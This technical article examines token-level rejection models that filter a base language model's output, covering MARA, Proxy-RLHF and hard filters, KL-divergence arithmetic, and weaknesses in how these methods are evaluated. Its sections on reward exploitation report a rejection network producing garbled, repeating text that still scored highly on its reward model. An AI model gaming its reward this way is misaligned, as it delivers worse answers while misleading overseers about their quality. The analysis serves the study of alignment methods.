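# Reward hacking and distribution shift in token-level rejection models

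## What a token-level rejection model does

A token-level rejection model is a small trained model that controls what a larger language model, called the base model, writes. It accepts or refuses the base model's output one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Developers use rejection models, like fine-tuning, to make the base model's answers more helpful or less harmful. Fine-tuning changes the base model's weights, which takes a lot of computing time and has to be repeated for every new base model. A rejection model leaves those weights unchanged, and it can be less than a thousandth of the base model's size.

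The drawback is that a rejection model learns from examples or from another model's scores, so it only approximates what people want and can be wrong. It may accept text it should reject when that text differs from its training data, and a procedure that searches for text the model will accept can find these errors far more often than chance would. Few papers have looked for this problem in rejection models themselves. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics or from related methods, and how much of it applies to rejection models depends on how the methods work.

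### Proposing and refusing a token

A language model takes a prefix, which is the prompt plus any text generated so far, and computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, until it draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. (Always taking the most likely token instead is called "greedy" decoding.) The program never removes a token from the prefix, so every later probability depends on the tokens already chosen.

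A token-level rejection model evaluates a candidate token after the language model computes the probabilities and before the token is appended. The simplest example is MARA (Micro token-level Accept-Reject Aligning), which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Token-level Accept or Reject*. MARA repeats the following loop.

1. The base model computes its next-token probabilities, and MARA keeps a short candidate set. Two cut-offs define the set: top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to p. The default settings are k = 50 and p = 0.95.
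2. MARA sorts the candidates by base probability, highest first.
3. The rejection model judges the first candidate. Its input is the base model's last hidden state for the prefix with the candidate already attached, that is, the vector of numbers from which the base model would go on to compute the following token. Its output is accept or reject.
4. An accepted token joins the text, and the loop returns to step 1. After a rejection, MARA drops the token and takes the next candidate to step 3. If it has refused all the others, it takes the last one regardless.

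Likelier tokens are tried first because they tend to fit the grammar and the context better, which lowers the risk of broken sentences.

The network has three fully connected layers, with listed widths of 4,096, 1,024 and 256. It has about 4 million parameters, compared with 8 billion in one of the base models that Zhang and colleagues used. It can be this small because it never processes text. The base model has already turned the prefix and the candidate token into a vector, called the hidden state, and the network only sorts these vectors into two classes. Since the hidden state includes the candidate, the base model needs a separate pass for each candidate. When a token is accepted, the same hidden state is used to compute the next set of probabilities, but each rejection adds an extra pass.

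In practice, MARA usually accepts one of the first few candidates. With Llama 3.2-1B as the base model, on a dataset of safety-related questions, Zhang and colleagues found that the first candidate made up 65.9 to 74.0 per cent of acceptances, and the first three over 95 per cent. Each position in the text has exactly one acceptance, so MARA rejected the most likely token at roughly a quarter to a third of positions. The first candidate's share fell as the cut-offs loosened. Part of that may be mechanical, because when the base model is confident and top-p is low, the candidate set can shrink to a single token, leaving no alternative to choose.

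### The chance of each candidate

Write aⱼ for the probability that the rejection model accepts the j-th candidate in the sorted list. MARA chooses the k-th candidate only if it refuses everything before it and then accepts, so

P(k-th candidate) = (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₖ₋₁) × aₖ

with the last candidate's acceptance set to 1. Multiplying these chances over all positions gives the probability of a whole text. The resulting distribution over texts is the filtered policy, the joint product of base model and rejection model.

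The base model's probabilities determine which tokens enter the candidate set and the order in which they are evaluated, but they do not appear in the formula. The hidden state may give the network some information about the base model's confidence, but this is not guaranteed.

If the rejection model accepts everything, MARA takes the first candidate at every step, which is greedy decoding rather than the base model's ordinary sampling. To reproduce ordinary sampling from the candidate set, the rejection model would have to accept each candidate with a probability equal to its share of the remaining probability. With base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for instance, it would need to accept the first candidate with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.6 and the third always. So a rejection in MARA need not mean that the token was bad, and an acceptable token may never be judged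 because an earlier one was accepted.

A hard filter treats the base probabilities with more respect. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, give each possible next token a score, remove every token whose score lies below a threshold, and rescale the rest:

P(token) = base probability of the token ÷ Z, if its score reaches the threshold; otherwise 0.

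Z is the acceptance mass, the total base probability of the tokens the filter accepts. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities of those tokens add up to 1. If Z is 0.8, the filter has removed a fifth of the base model's probability at that step and scaled up the rest by a quarter. The rule is undefined when Z is zero, and Einbinder and colleagues assume this never happens.

A program can apply the same rule without computing Z. It draws a token from the base model, tests it, and draws again if the test fails. This gives exactly the filtered distribution and takes 1/Z draws on average. After a rejection, the hard filter draws again from the base model, while MARA moves to the next token in a ranking. A hard filter that accepts every token has Z = 1 and leaves the base model's distribution unchanged.

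### One step with four tokens

The numbers in this example are invented. A user asks what to do about a neighbour's barking dog, the answer so far is "You could", and the candidate set has four tokens. The rejection model assigns each token an acceptance probability, and the hard filter uses these probabilities as scores, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Candidate | Base probability | Acceptance score | Chance under MARA | Chance under the hard filter |
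|---|---|---|---|---|
| poison | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0 |
| talk | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.500 |
| record | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.076 | 0.333 |
| move | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.019 | 0.167 |

MARA must reject "poison" and then accept "talk" to output "talk", so the probability of "talk" is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. To output "record", it must first reject both "poison" and "talk", which gives 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.076. "Move" gets the remaining probability. The hard filter removes "poison", the only token below the threshold. Z is then 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60, and each remaining token's base probability is divided by Z.

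Both rules suppress "poison" completely or almost completely. Among the harmless tokens, the base model favours "talk" over "record" by 3 to 2. The hard filter keeps that ratio, but MARA raises it to about 11 to 1 because "talk" comes up first, even though the rejection model scored the two almost the same. If the network gave a yes or no with a cutoff of 0.5 instead of a probability, MARA would write "talk" every time.

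If we flatten the base probabilities to 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 and keep the scores the same, MARA's probabilities do not change, while those of the hard filter's three survivors move to 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. If "talk" and "record" then swap base probabilities, to 0.24 and 0.26 respectively, the hard filter's output changes only slightly. Under MARA, the probability of "talk" drops from 0.855 to 0.171 because "record" now comes before it. MARA is therefore unaffected by large changes in base probability that preserve the order, but very sensitive to small ones that reverse it.

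### Related methods

Some methods apply the same test to larger pieces of text. In STARS, by Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), the base model writes a segment of fixed length (15 or 30 tokens in their experiments), a reward model scores the text so far, and the program either keeps the segment or discards it and samples another. The reward model is in the Llama-7B class, much larger than MARA's network. STARS is a variation on *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024), or CARDS, which ends a segment where the base model becomes uncertain about its next token. Quamar and colleagues object that a base model can be confidently wrong, in which case the check comes late. In their measurements, CARDS discarded an average of 45.2 tokens per rejection, compared with 15 for STARS with 15-token segments.

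Other methods use a second language model to replace rejected tokens. *On the Rejection Criterion for Proxy-based Test-time Alignment* (Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro, 2026) describes a common scheme in which a large base model drafts a token and a rule keeps or rejects it. After a rejection, a small, already aligned model draws the replacement. Nudging rejects whenever the base model's highest probability is below a threshold, while KAD rejects when the probability of the drafted token itself is too low. Hammal and colleagues propose comparing that probability with the small model's best guess. All three rules are based on confidence and use no trained rejection network, and the small model can draw the same token the rule just rejected. Findings therefore do not automatically transfer between these methods and learned rejection models.

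Another family of methods adjusts token probabilities without rejecting any tokens. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise* (2024) describes the general approach, in which the language model stays frozen and a reward model adjusts token scores during decoding. One common version multiplies each token's base probability by an exponential function of its score, so low-scoring tokens become less likely but never impossible. ARGS, which also belongs to this family, adds a weighted score to the base probability of each leading candidate and picks the one with the highest total.

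### What the scores stand for

A reward model gives a text a numerical score for how good it is. It is trained on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a person's verdict on which is better. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's by minimising −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the better and the worse answer and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers score equally, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50 per cent, and if the first scores 2 points higher, it is about 88 per cent. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 7 has no meaning on its own.

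A learned scorer measures a proxy score. The true objective is what its designers care about, such as whether the answer helps and does no harm. The two usually rise together on text like the training comparisons. Reward hacking, or over-optimisation, means raising the proxy score in ways that leave the true objective unchanged or lower it. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, explains that as optimising the proxy moves a system away from its starting model, true quality typically gets worse eventually. This is an instance of Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure). Zhang and colleagues train MARA's rejection network to raise a reward model's scores.

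Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. For a rejection model trained on English safety questions, a request for a shell script is one example. Shift can also occur on familiar prompts, because the model's earlier choices affect the prefixes it evaluates later.

Shift matters because it causes two kinds of error. The model can accept a token it should have refused (a false acceptance) or refuse one it should have accepted (a false rejection), such as "kill" in advice about a frozen computer program. Deciding which tokens to accept is hard because few are harmful on their own. In the example above, "talk" could begin a sensible suggestion, or it could begin "talk to him at the door while a friend takes the dog". Einbinder and colleagues define the value of a prefix as the probability that the finished text will be acceptable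 if the base model continues from there. A false acceptance is then an accepted token that leads to a prefix whose true value is below the threshold, regardless of its estimated value. They count the opposite error over whole texts, calling an intervention unnecessary if it changes a text that would otherwise have been safe.

### Measuring the distance from the base model

Every rejection moves the output away from what the base model would have written. The usual measure of how far is the KL divergence. For a new distribution q and a base distribution p it is

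KL(q ‖ p) = the sum, over all outcomes, of q × log(q ÷ p)

with natural logarithms, which makes the unit the nat. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it becomes infinite if q gives any chance to an outcome that p rules out. In the four-token example the hard filter's distribution lies 0.51 nats from the base model's and MARA's lies 0.69. A MARA network that accepted all four tokens would lie 0.92 nats away, the distance to always writing "poison". The number registers change of any sort, good or bad. Researchers like it small because the base model's abilities then largely survive, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

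KL divergence also lets one compare methods that work in different ways, and the standard point of comparison is best-of-N. The base model writes N complete answers to the same prompt, a scorer ranks them, and the program returns the top one. No weights change here either, and N sets how hard the procedure selects for a high score. Its distance from the base model obeys a simple bound:

KL(best-of-N ‖ base) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

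The distance is 0.64 nats for N = 4, about 3.6 for N = 100, and about 5.9 for N = 1,000. It grows slowly, by less than 2.5 nats for each tenfold increase in N at these larger values.

The formula can be derived by ranking all possible answers by score and describing each draw by its position u in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If no single answer has noticeable probability, an ordinary draw's position is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The position of the best of N draws has density N·uᴺ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. Its KL divergence from the even spread is the average of log(N·uᴺ⁻¹), or log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. Mroueh derives the same result using exponential random variables instead of positions, and shows that it holds even when different answers can share a score.

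Many earlier papers treated the formula as an equality. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, and gave an example in which it is far too high. In it, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the scorer prefers 1. Once the program has drawn a 1, more draws can't change the output. Best-of-N returns 0 only if all N draws are 0, which has probability 1/2ᴺ. As N grows, the output settles on 1 and the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit.

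The formula log N − (N − 1)/N is close to the true distance when repeats are rare. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, so with 100 draws and no answer likelier than one in a million, the error is below 0.02 nats. Long answers usually meet such a condition, but single tokens do not. In the example, "poison" alone had a probability of 0.40, and at that level the error bound for two draws is 1.6 nats, more than the formula's own value of 0.19. The formula can therefore be used as a close approximation of the distance when selecting among whole texts, but only as an upper bound when selecting among next tokens.

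## How a rejection model can exploit the reward model that trains it

When a developer keeps training a language model while a filter checks its output, training reinforces whatever gets through, so the model can drift towards text that the filter wrongly accepts. A frozen base model can't drift this way, because it gives the same prefix the same next-token probabilities no matter how many tokens the filter has rejected. This advantage lasts until someone trains the base model on the accepted text.

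The argument covers only the large model, though. Zhang and colleagues train MARA's rejection model by reinforcement learning to raise a reward model's score. This training can teach the small network, instead of the large one, to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The small network has many ways to respond to that pressure. *Proxy-RLHF* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2024) describes an earlier accept-reject method from several of MARA's developers, in which the network can reach any token by rejecting all the likelier ones first. The paper uses this point to argue that proposing tokens in a fixed order does not reduce variety, but it also means that freezing the base model does little to determine the answer. With only two candidates at each of 100 positions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers, about 10³⁰, and the rejection model determines which one the user sees.

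### The training reward

MARA's training treats an answer as a long series of accept-or-reject decisions. The reward model cannot say much about a single token, so it scores the answer only once it is complete. Two scorers from a family called Beaver do this, each with 7 billion parameters. One gives a helpfulness score and the other a cost score, which is negative for a safe answer. The final reward combines them:

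final reward = w₁ × helpfulness score − w₂ × cost score

Zhang and colleagues set both weights to 1 for Llama base models. For Mistral models they doubled the weight on helpfulness, because they found those models already favoured safety over usefulness.

Each decision also carries a penalty of λ times the KL divergence between the filtered policy and the base model, with λ = 0.1 by default. Zhang and colleagues expect a network optimized for a high score to pick unnatural tokens, and the penalty discourages this form of reward hacking. The penalty is smallest when MARA reproduces the base model's ordinary sampling. Accepting every token doesn't minimize it, because that amounts to greedy decoding.

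The rejection model makes several hundred decisions per answer but is scored only after the last token, so it is hard to tell from the score which decisions earned it. The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, handles this with a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the reward still to come from an unfinished answer. The rejection model (the "actor") learns to make decisions that the critic rates highly. MARA's critic makes two predictions, and the actor uses the lower one to guard against overestimates. "Soft" refers to a bonus for uncertainty between accept and reject, which keeps the actor trying alternatives. Zhang and colleagues preferred this algorithm to PPO, the usual choice for fine-tuning language models, because machines can collect samples continuously without waiting for one another.

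The algorithm also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a decision 100 steps before the end gets credit for about 37 per cent of the final score, and one 500 steps before the end gets credit for less than 1 per cent.

In this procedure, the training signal is the same whether a score rose because the answer improved or because the Beaver models overrate that kind of answer.

### Gains over the unaided model

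Zhang and colleagues trained mainly on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 83,400 preference pairs with labels for safety and helpfulness. They tested seven base models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts from that dataset and from two other collections of risky questions, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. For each prompt they compared the base model's answer with and without MARA, and summed up the comparisons as a preference rate:

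preference rate = (wins − losses) ÷ (wins + ties + losses)

With Llama 3.1-8B on 199 SafeRLHF prompts, MARA won 98 comparisons, tied 82 and lost 19, a net win rate (wins minus losses, as a share of all comparisons) of +39.70 per cent. The average over all seven base models was +26.28 per cent on SafeRLHF, +25.88 on BeaverTails and +33.64 on HarmfulQA. Llama models gained far more than Mistral models. The largest gain was +62.09 per cent, for Llama 3.1-8B on HarmfulQA, and the smallest was +4.52, for Mistral-7B-v0.2 on SafeRLHF.

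The preference rate mostly rose when the rejection model had more candidates to choose from. For Llama 3.1-8B, it rose from +26.63 per cent with about 6 candidates (k = 10, p = 0.7) to +44.22 per cent with about 27 (k = 40, p = 0.9), though the best result, +45.23 per cent, came with only 14. The top-p cut-off mattered much more than top-k. At p = 0.9 the rate was at least +40.70 per cent for every value of k, compared with at most +30.65 per cent at p = 0.7 or 0.8.

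Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise in the preference rate to the greater diversity of tokens. That may be right, since a wider choice gives the network more good continuations to find. But it also gives the network more chances to find text that the Beaver models overrate, which would also raise the preference rate.

### Scoring with the training reward

The preference rate cannot distinguish between these explanations because MARA's evaluation uses the same two Beaver models that supplied the training reward. An answer wins if it scores better on both models, loses if it scores worse on both, and otherwise ties. The results therefore show that training raised the proxy scores and that the rise carried over to other prompts. They can't reveal reward hacking, since an answer that exploits a Beaver error in training will exploit the same error in the test.

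Zhang and colleagues do give a reason for requiring both scores to improve. Many aligned models simply refuse difficult prompts, which is safe and useless, and a test of harmlessness alone would reward them for it. Counting a safer but less helpful answer as a tie denies it that reward. The worry is a good one, but the rule does less about it than one might think. Divide the prompts into four shares:

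- a, where MARA's answer scores better on both;
- b, where it scores worse on both;
- c, where it is more helpful but less safe;
- d, where it is safer but less helpful.

Then, if no scores are exactly equal,

net helpfulness gain = (a + c) − (b + d)

net harmlessness gain = (a + d) − (b + c)

and the average of the two is a − b, which is the preference rate. The trade-offs cancel out. A rejection model can make answers much less helpful and still get a positive preference rate, provided the harmlessness score rises by more.

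This happened with the Mistral models. With the weights Zhang and colleagues chose for them, the net helpfulness gain was negative in eight of nine comparisons (three models on three datasets), but every preference rate was positive. For Mistral-7B-v0.3 on HarmfulQA, helpfulness fell by 42.62 per cent, harmlessness rose by 64.75, and the preference rate was +11.07.

They also varied the weights in the training reward. For Mistral-7B-v0.2 on SafeRLHF, they report these changes relative to the unaided model, in per cent:

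| Training reward | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score only | +24.62 | −20.60 | +2.01 |
| Cost score only | −91.96 | +40.70 | −1.01 |
| Equal weights | −22.61 | +35.68 | +6.53 |
| Helpfulness weighted double | −20.60 | +30.15 | +4.52 |

The −91.96 is probably a misprint. The average of −91.96 and +40.70 is about −26, but the last column shows −1.01. Of the 36 combinations of model, dataset and weighting in this experiment, 34 match the averaging rule to within half a point, and this is one of the two exceptions. If the other two numbers in the row are right, helpfulness fell by about 43 per cent, which is in line with the falls of 55.78 and 39.70 per cent for the other two Mistral versions.

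Even with that correction, the single-score rows are the most informative part of MARA's evaluation, because in those rows the rejection model was trained with only one of the two Beaver models. The score from the omitted model fell in all 18 comparisons. This isn't necessarily reward hacking, because safety and helpfulness conflict on prompts like these: refusing a dangerous request makes an answer safer but less helpful. But the drops show that the rejection model can lower aspects of quality that its reward doesn't measure, and human preferences include much that neither Beaver score measures.

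A comparison with Aligner counts mildly in MARA's favour. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate language model to rewrite finished answers. It learned from corrections by GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators, not from Beaver scores. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on Beaver scores, MARA led the 7-billion-parameter Aligner by an average of 5.60 points on SafeRLHF and 4.37 on BeaverTails, and trailed by 1.76 on HarmfulQA. MARA's lead would probably be bigger if its gains came mostly from Beaver errors, because Aligner never trained against Beaver. Zhang and colleagues say they follow Aligner's evaluation method, but they used Beaver scores where Ji and colleagues relied on GPT-4 and human evaluators.

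### What the KL penalty achieves

The penalty is MARA's main defence against reward hacking. To test its effect, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with λ at 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 and tracked both Beaver scores. With Llama 3.2-1B, helpfulness ended at about 5 and cost at about −10 in every setting. With Mistral-7B-v0.3, the scores settled near 8 and −12. The runs differed in speed and stability, and λ = 0.1 balanced the two well.

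Zhang and colleagues conclude that the final performance is fairly robust to the choice of λ, which is true of the proxy scores they report. But the result is puzzling as evidence about reward hacking. If the penalty restrained the network, increasing λ should hold it closer to the base model and usually lower its score, yet a hundredfold increase barely changed the score.

The candidate set may already limit the network so much that the penalty has little effect. Or the networks trained with a light penalty may have moved further from the base model and written stranger text, but still reached similar scores. The reported results don't include the final KL divergences or evaluations by any other judge, so they don't show which explanation is right. The experiment also doesn't include λ = 0, which would show what happens without the penalty.

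### High scores for garbled text

The clearest sign of reward hacking in a token-level rejection model comes from Proxy-RLHF. It used much the same accept-reject loop as MARA, with Alpaca-7B as the base model and the Beaver helpfulness score as the only training reward. Zhu and colleagues found that this scorer picked the answer people preferred in 62.03 per cent of test pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, which leaves many errors for a rejection model to exploit.

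Proxy-RLHF limits the network with a threshold, pₜ. When the average base probability of the remaining tokens drops below pₜ, the network must accept the next one. Zhu and colleagues argue that top-k and top-p are not enough by themselves, because a very unlikely token can become almost certain to be chosen if the network rejects everything ahead of it. Lowering pₜ lets the network reject more tokens before it must accept one.

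The mean Beaver score on 1,899 test prompts rose each time they lowered the threshold:

| Threshold pₜ | Mean Beaver score after full training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −9.99 |
| 0.01 | −6.72 |
| 0.001 | −3.18 |
| 0.0001 | −2.92 |

Zhu and colleagues warn that the output could become irregular at the two lowest thresholds. Their example, from the lowest threshold, answers a question about banning two Chinese telecoms companies from the United States. It starts as a slightly awkward opinion, picks up misspelt and invented words, and ends by repeating "Digital Security in" over and over. Its Beaver score was −1.93, better than the average score at every threshold.

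This looks like reward hacking, although Zhu and colleagues don't call it that. It is a single example, and they don't say how often such text appeared. Scores for different prompts are also hard to compare, because a reward model learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt. A sensible answer to the same question might have scored much higher than −1.93. Still, the setting with the best average score also produced garbled text, which the score did not reveal. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the threshold is necessary. MARA has no such threshold and relies on top-k, top-p and the KL penalty.

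### Judges that took no part in training

Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare Proxy-RLHF's answers with those of the unaided Alpaca-7B. Proxy-RLHF had a win rate of 63.24 per cent, against 61.24 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback and 42.65 per cent for DPO, which fine-tunes a model directly on preference pairs. So a rejection model trained on Beaver scores can produce answers that also score well with a different judge. But they report only Beaver scores for the different thresholds, so it is unclear whether the GPT-4 win rate would have kept rising as the threshold fell.

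Some related methods, which adjust token probabilities without rejecting anything, have also been tested with outside judges. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to rescale reward scores during decoding and uses GPT-4 to check for reward hacking. On 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated ARGS with the rescaled reward as tied with or better than ordinary ARGS 66.7 per cent of the time. Both systems are reward-guided, so this comparison does not show whether either improves on the base model. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) adds GPT-4o as a second judge on 100 examples from each of two benchmarks, to check that its gains are not specific to the reward model in its main evaluation.

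Nobody appears to have published a comparison of MARA with the unaided base model that uses a judge from outside the Beaver family. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026), by a separate group, Zhu, Li and colleagues, comes closest. It reports that MARA's network gave accept and reject nearly equal probability on most tokens, for both safety questions and general requests. This may come partly from the training method, which rewards uncertainty between the two.

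They then built TUSA, which follows the rejection model only where it is relatively confident and the candidate is an uncommon word, and otherwise keeps the base model's token. TUSA bypassed the rejection model at about half of all positions, yet it beat full MARA on Beaver scores in 14 of 15 comparisons across five base models and three safety datasets. On SafeRLHF, it also scored an average of 7.9 points higher than a version that applied the rejection model equally often but at random positions, so some of MARA's decisions are clearly more useful than others.

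Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison for one base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1 on SafeRLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. TUSA's advantage over MARA was 17.6 per cent with GPT-4 and 15.6 per cent with Beaver. The answers therefore also improved by an outside judge's measure when the rejection model made fewer decisions. The test did not include the unaided model, so it does not show whether MARA improved on it.

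Zhu and colleagues defend Beaver as a judge on the grounds that it is open, cheap and reproducible. They also checked it against human annotators on 100 responses, and it agreed with them 81 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 87 per cent on harmlessness, compared with 79 and 91 per cent for GPT-4o. This supports using Beaver on ordinary answers. It is less reassuring about answers from a network trained to raise Beaver's scores, because training steers the network towards answers that Beaver scores too highly, and these may be rare in a general sample.

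Their results also raise doubt about the size of MARA's gains. With Llama 3.1-8B, TUSA beat the unaided model by 9.1 per cent on SafeRLHF and beat MARA by 3.5. On HarmfulQA, it beat the unaided model by 4.5 and MARA by 7.4. If preference rates could be subtracted, MARA would be about 6 points better than the unaided model on SafeRLHF and about 3 points worse on HarmfulQA. Zhang and colleagues reported gains of 39.70 and 62.09, respectively. This is not a failed replication, because preference rates can't be subtracted exactly and the two groups list different training settings, with at most 2,100 episodes in the later work and 20,000 in the original. But both groups used Beaver as the judge, so the gap suggests that even MARA's proxy gains depend heavily on the details of training.

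## How small rejections add up over a whole text

A rejection model that rejects only a small share of the base model's tokens can move the finished text far from what the base model would have written, because the changes multiply across tokens. The total change is easy to calculate for a hard filter, which removes every token below a threshold and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

### From one token to two hundred

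At each step, a hard filter divides the base probability of every surviving token by Z, the acceptance mass. For a text of n tokens that survives to the end,

P(text with the filter) ÷ P(text without it) = 1/Z₁ × 1/Z₂ × … × 1/Zₙ

The probability of a text that contains a refused token drops to zero. Z depends on the prefix, so the probabilities of two texts without refused tokens can increase by very different factors.

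The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the texts that the filter produces:

KL(filtered ‖ base) = the expected sum of −log Z over all tokens

The table applies both formulas to filters with the same Z at every step. Its last column gives the N at which best-of-N would reach the same distance, according to the formula log N − (N − 1)/N.

| Probability refused per step | Tokens | KL (nats) | Gain of each surviving text | Matching N |
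|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 1.2 times | 2 |
| 1% | 200 | 2.0 | 7.5 times | 19 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10.1 | 23,000 times | 63,000 |
| 10% | 200 | 21.1 | 1.4 billion times | 3.9 billion |

In the last row, Z is 0.9. Each step adds only 0.105 nats of KL divergence, but after 200 steps every surviving text is about 1.4 billion times as likely as it was without the filter. Best-of-N would have to generate at least 3.9 billion complete answers to reach the same divergence, while the filter needs to draw only about 222 tokens in total.

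Real filters refuse different shares of the probability at different steps. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) measured the KL divergence at each step on a task where the output had to match a pattern, and found it small at most steps. The total then depends on a few difficult steps, but it can still be large. If a filter removes half the probability at 20 steps and nothing at the other 180, surviving texts become about a million times more likely than without the filter.

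### Distance and selection pressure

Two methods with the same KL divergence can optimize the proxy score to different degrees. For example, if the base model's most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at all 200 positions, greedy decoding gives a KL divergence of 21 nats from ordinary sampling, even though no scorer influenced the choices.

Best-of-N uses all of its distance to raise the proxy score. At N = 3.9 billion, it would return the highest-scoring of 3.9 billion answers, so any answer whose score is far too high would have a good chance of being returned. A hard filter with a threshold of 0.5, by contrast, treats tokens that score 0.6 and 0.9 alike. The filter's 21 nats could also come from something unrelated to the proxy score, such as avoiding a long list of harmless words.

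The KL divergence is more useful as a limit on what can go wrong. To turn a one-in-a-thousand kind of answer into the only kind, a method has to move the model's distribution by at least 6.9 nats. A filter that moves it by 0.2 nats can't do this, but one that moves it by 21 nats could, though it won't necessarily.

### Rejecting whole texts

A program can instead let the base model finish, check the complete text, and start again if the text fails. If a fraction A of the base model's texts pass, each passing text becomes 1/A times as likely, and the KL divergence from the base model is −log A. That is 0.69 nats if half the texts pass and 4.6 nats if one in a hundred passes, regardless of their length.

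Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, show that no other method whose output always passes the check can stay closer to the base model. The distance of any such method splits into two parts:

KL(method ‖ base) = −log A + KL(method ‖ whole-text rejection)

Whole-text rejection also preserves the relative odds of texts that pass the check. If the base model is 100 times more likely to write one passing text than another, that ratio stays the same after rejection, so the check does not distort the information about the world in the model's probabilities.

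In the 200-token case, the two approaches would diverge equally from the base model if whole-text rejection accepted only texts in which the filter would refuse no token, because the base model produces such a text only once in 1.4 billion samples. But suppose half the base model's texts are acceptable, and the filter produces only acceptable ones. Whole-text rejection then diverges from the base model by 0.69 nats, while the filter diverges by 20.4 nats more without being any safer.

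A learned check makes mistakes under either approach, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce undesirable text if the check is wrong. Whole-text rejection limits how much more common such mistakes can become. If one base-model answer in a thousand is bad but passes, and half of all answers pass, then two in a thousand of the final answers are bad. With token-level rejection, a gain of 1.4 billion could turn a one-in-a-billion mistake into the usual output. Computing time also soon limits how far whole-text rejection can be pushed, since it needs 1/A complete texts on average, but token-level rejection has no such limit.

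### Why filtering tokens differs from conditioning

Whole-text rejection produces the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being acceptable. A token-level filter can produce quite a different distribution, even if it correctly classifies every token it evaluates.

Suppose a text begins with token A with probability 0.9 or token B with probability 0.1. Only 1 per cent of texts that begin with A are acceptable, but all texts that begin with B are. Overall, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.9 per cent of texts are acceptable. A filter that rejects a token only when a violation appears accepts either token at the first step, so 90 per cent of the filtered texts begin with A. Only 0.009 ÷ 0.109 = 8.3 per cent of the base model's acceptable texts begin with A.

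All the A texts the filter produces must then have one of the rare acceptable endings, which makes those texts 100 times more likely on average, while texts that begin with B become no more likely. Whole-text rejection makes both kinds 9.2 times more likely. Its distribution is 2.22 nats from the base model, compared with at least 4.14 for the filter.

Bayes' rule gives the correct probability for each token:

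P(token, given an acceptable text) = base probability × value after the token ÷ value before it

Here A's value (its chance of an acceptable ending) is 0.01, B's is 1, and the value before either is chosen is 0.109. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) identifies this rule as a Doob h-transform, a standard way to condition a random process on its outcome. A filter that only removes violations in effect gives every surviving token the same value. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a filter gives the correct probabilities only when the surviving tokens' values are equal.

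Einbinder and colleagues prove that, among rules that never choose a token below the threshold, a hard filter stays as close as possible to the base model at each step. As the example shows, staying closest at each step does not always give the closest distribution over whole texts. However, their filter takes later tokens into account, because it tests the estimated value of the new prefix. With the true values and a threshold of 0.5, it would reject A immediately and end up 2.30 nats from the base model, close to the minimum. MARA's network could also learn to reject A, since its training reward depends on the finished answer. The 90 per cent figure therefore applies to filters that don't take later tokens into account.

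Even with foresight, an efficient model cannot always match the conditioned distribution exactly. Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt), no efficient token-by-token model can reproduce that distribution for some combinations of base model and check. The result applies to a base model with a small rejection network, since together they form an efficient token-by-token model. The proof uses texts that state a logic puzzle and then propose a solution. If only correct solutions pass the check, every surviving text begins with a solvable puzzle, so the model would have to recognise solvable puzzles before writing a solution. This is a worst-case result and does not show that ordinary safety checks are this hard.

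### Dead ends and forced tokens

A filter that checks only the text so far can lead to a point where no good continuation passes. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a rule that bans words of more than five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but it can't then finish the last word. Z drops sharply at this point because almost all the probability is on forbidden tokens. They use a low Z to detect such dead ends.

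Kim and colleagues describe a milder case, a ban on the word "malaria". Conditioning on texts without the word would make the model less likely to start a sentence about mosquitoes raising the risk of something. A token filter doesn't change how likely the model is to start that sentence, and only blocks "malaria" when the model is about to write it. The model may then name another disease, which passes the filter but could make the sentence false.

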